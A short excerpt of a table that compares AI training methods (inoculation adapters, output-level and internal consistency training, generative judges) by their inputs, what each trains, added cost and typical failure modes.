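| Inoculation adapter | Examples of the unwanted trait alone | Temporary weights during training | None | Can weaken wanted traits |
| Output-level consistency | Clean and altered requests | Which target goes with which input | None | Can reinforce existing faults |
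| Internal consistency | Matching requests and access to internal activity | The model's internal activity | None | Can worsen faults that build up over a conversation |
| Generative judge | Verdicts, with or without reasons | The judge's output | More text if reasons come first | A poor reason can mislead a later verdict |
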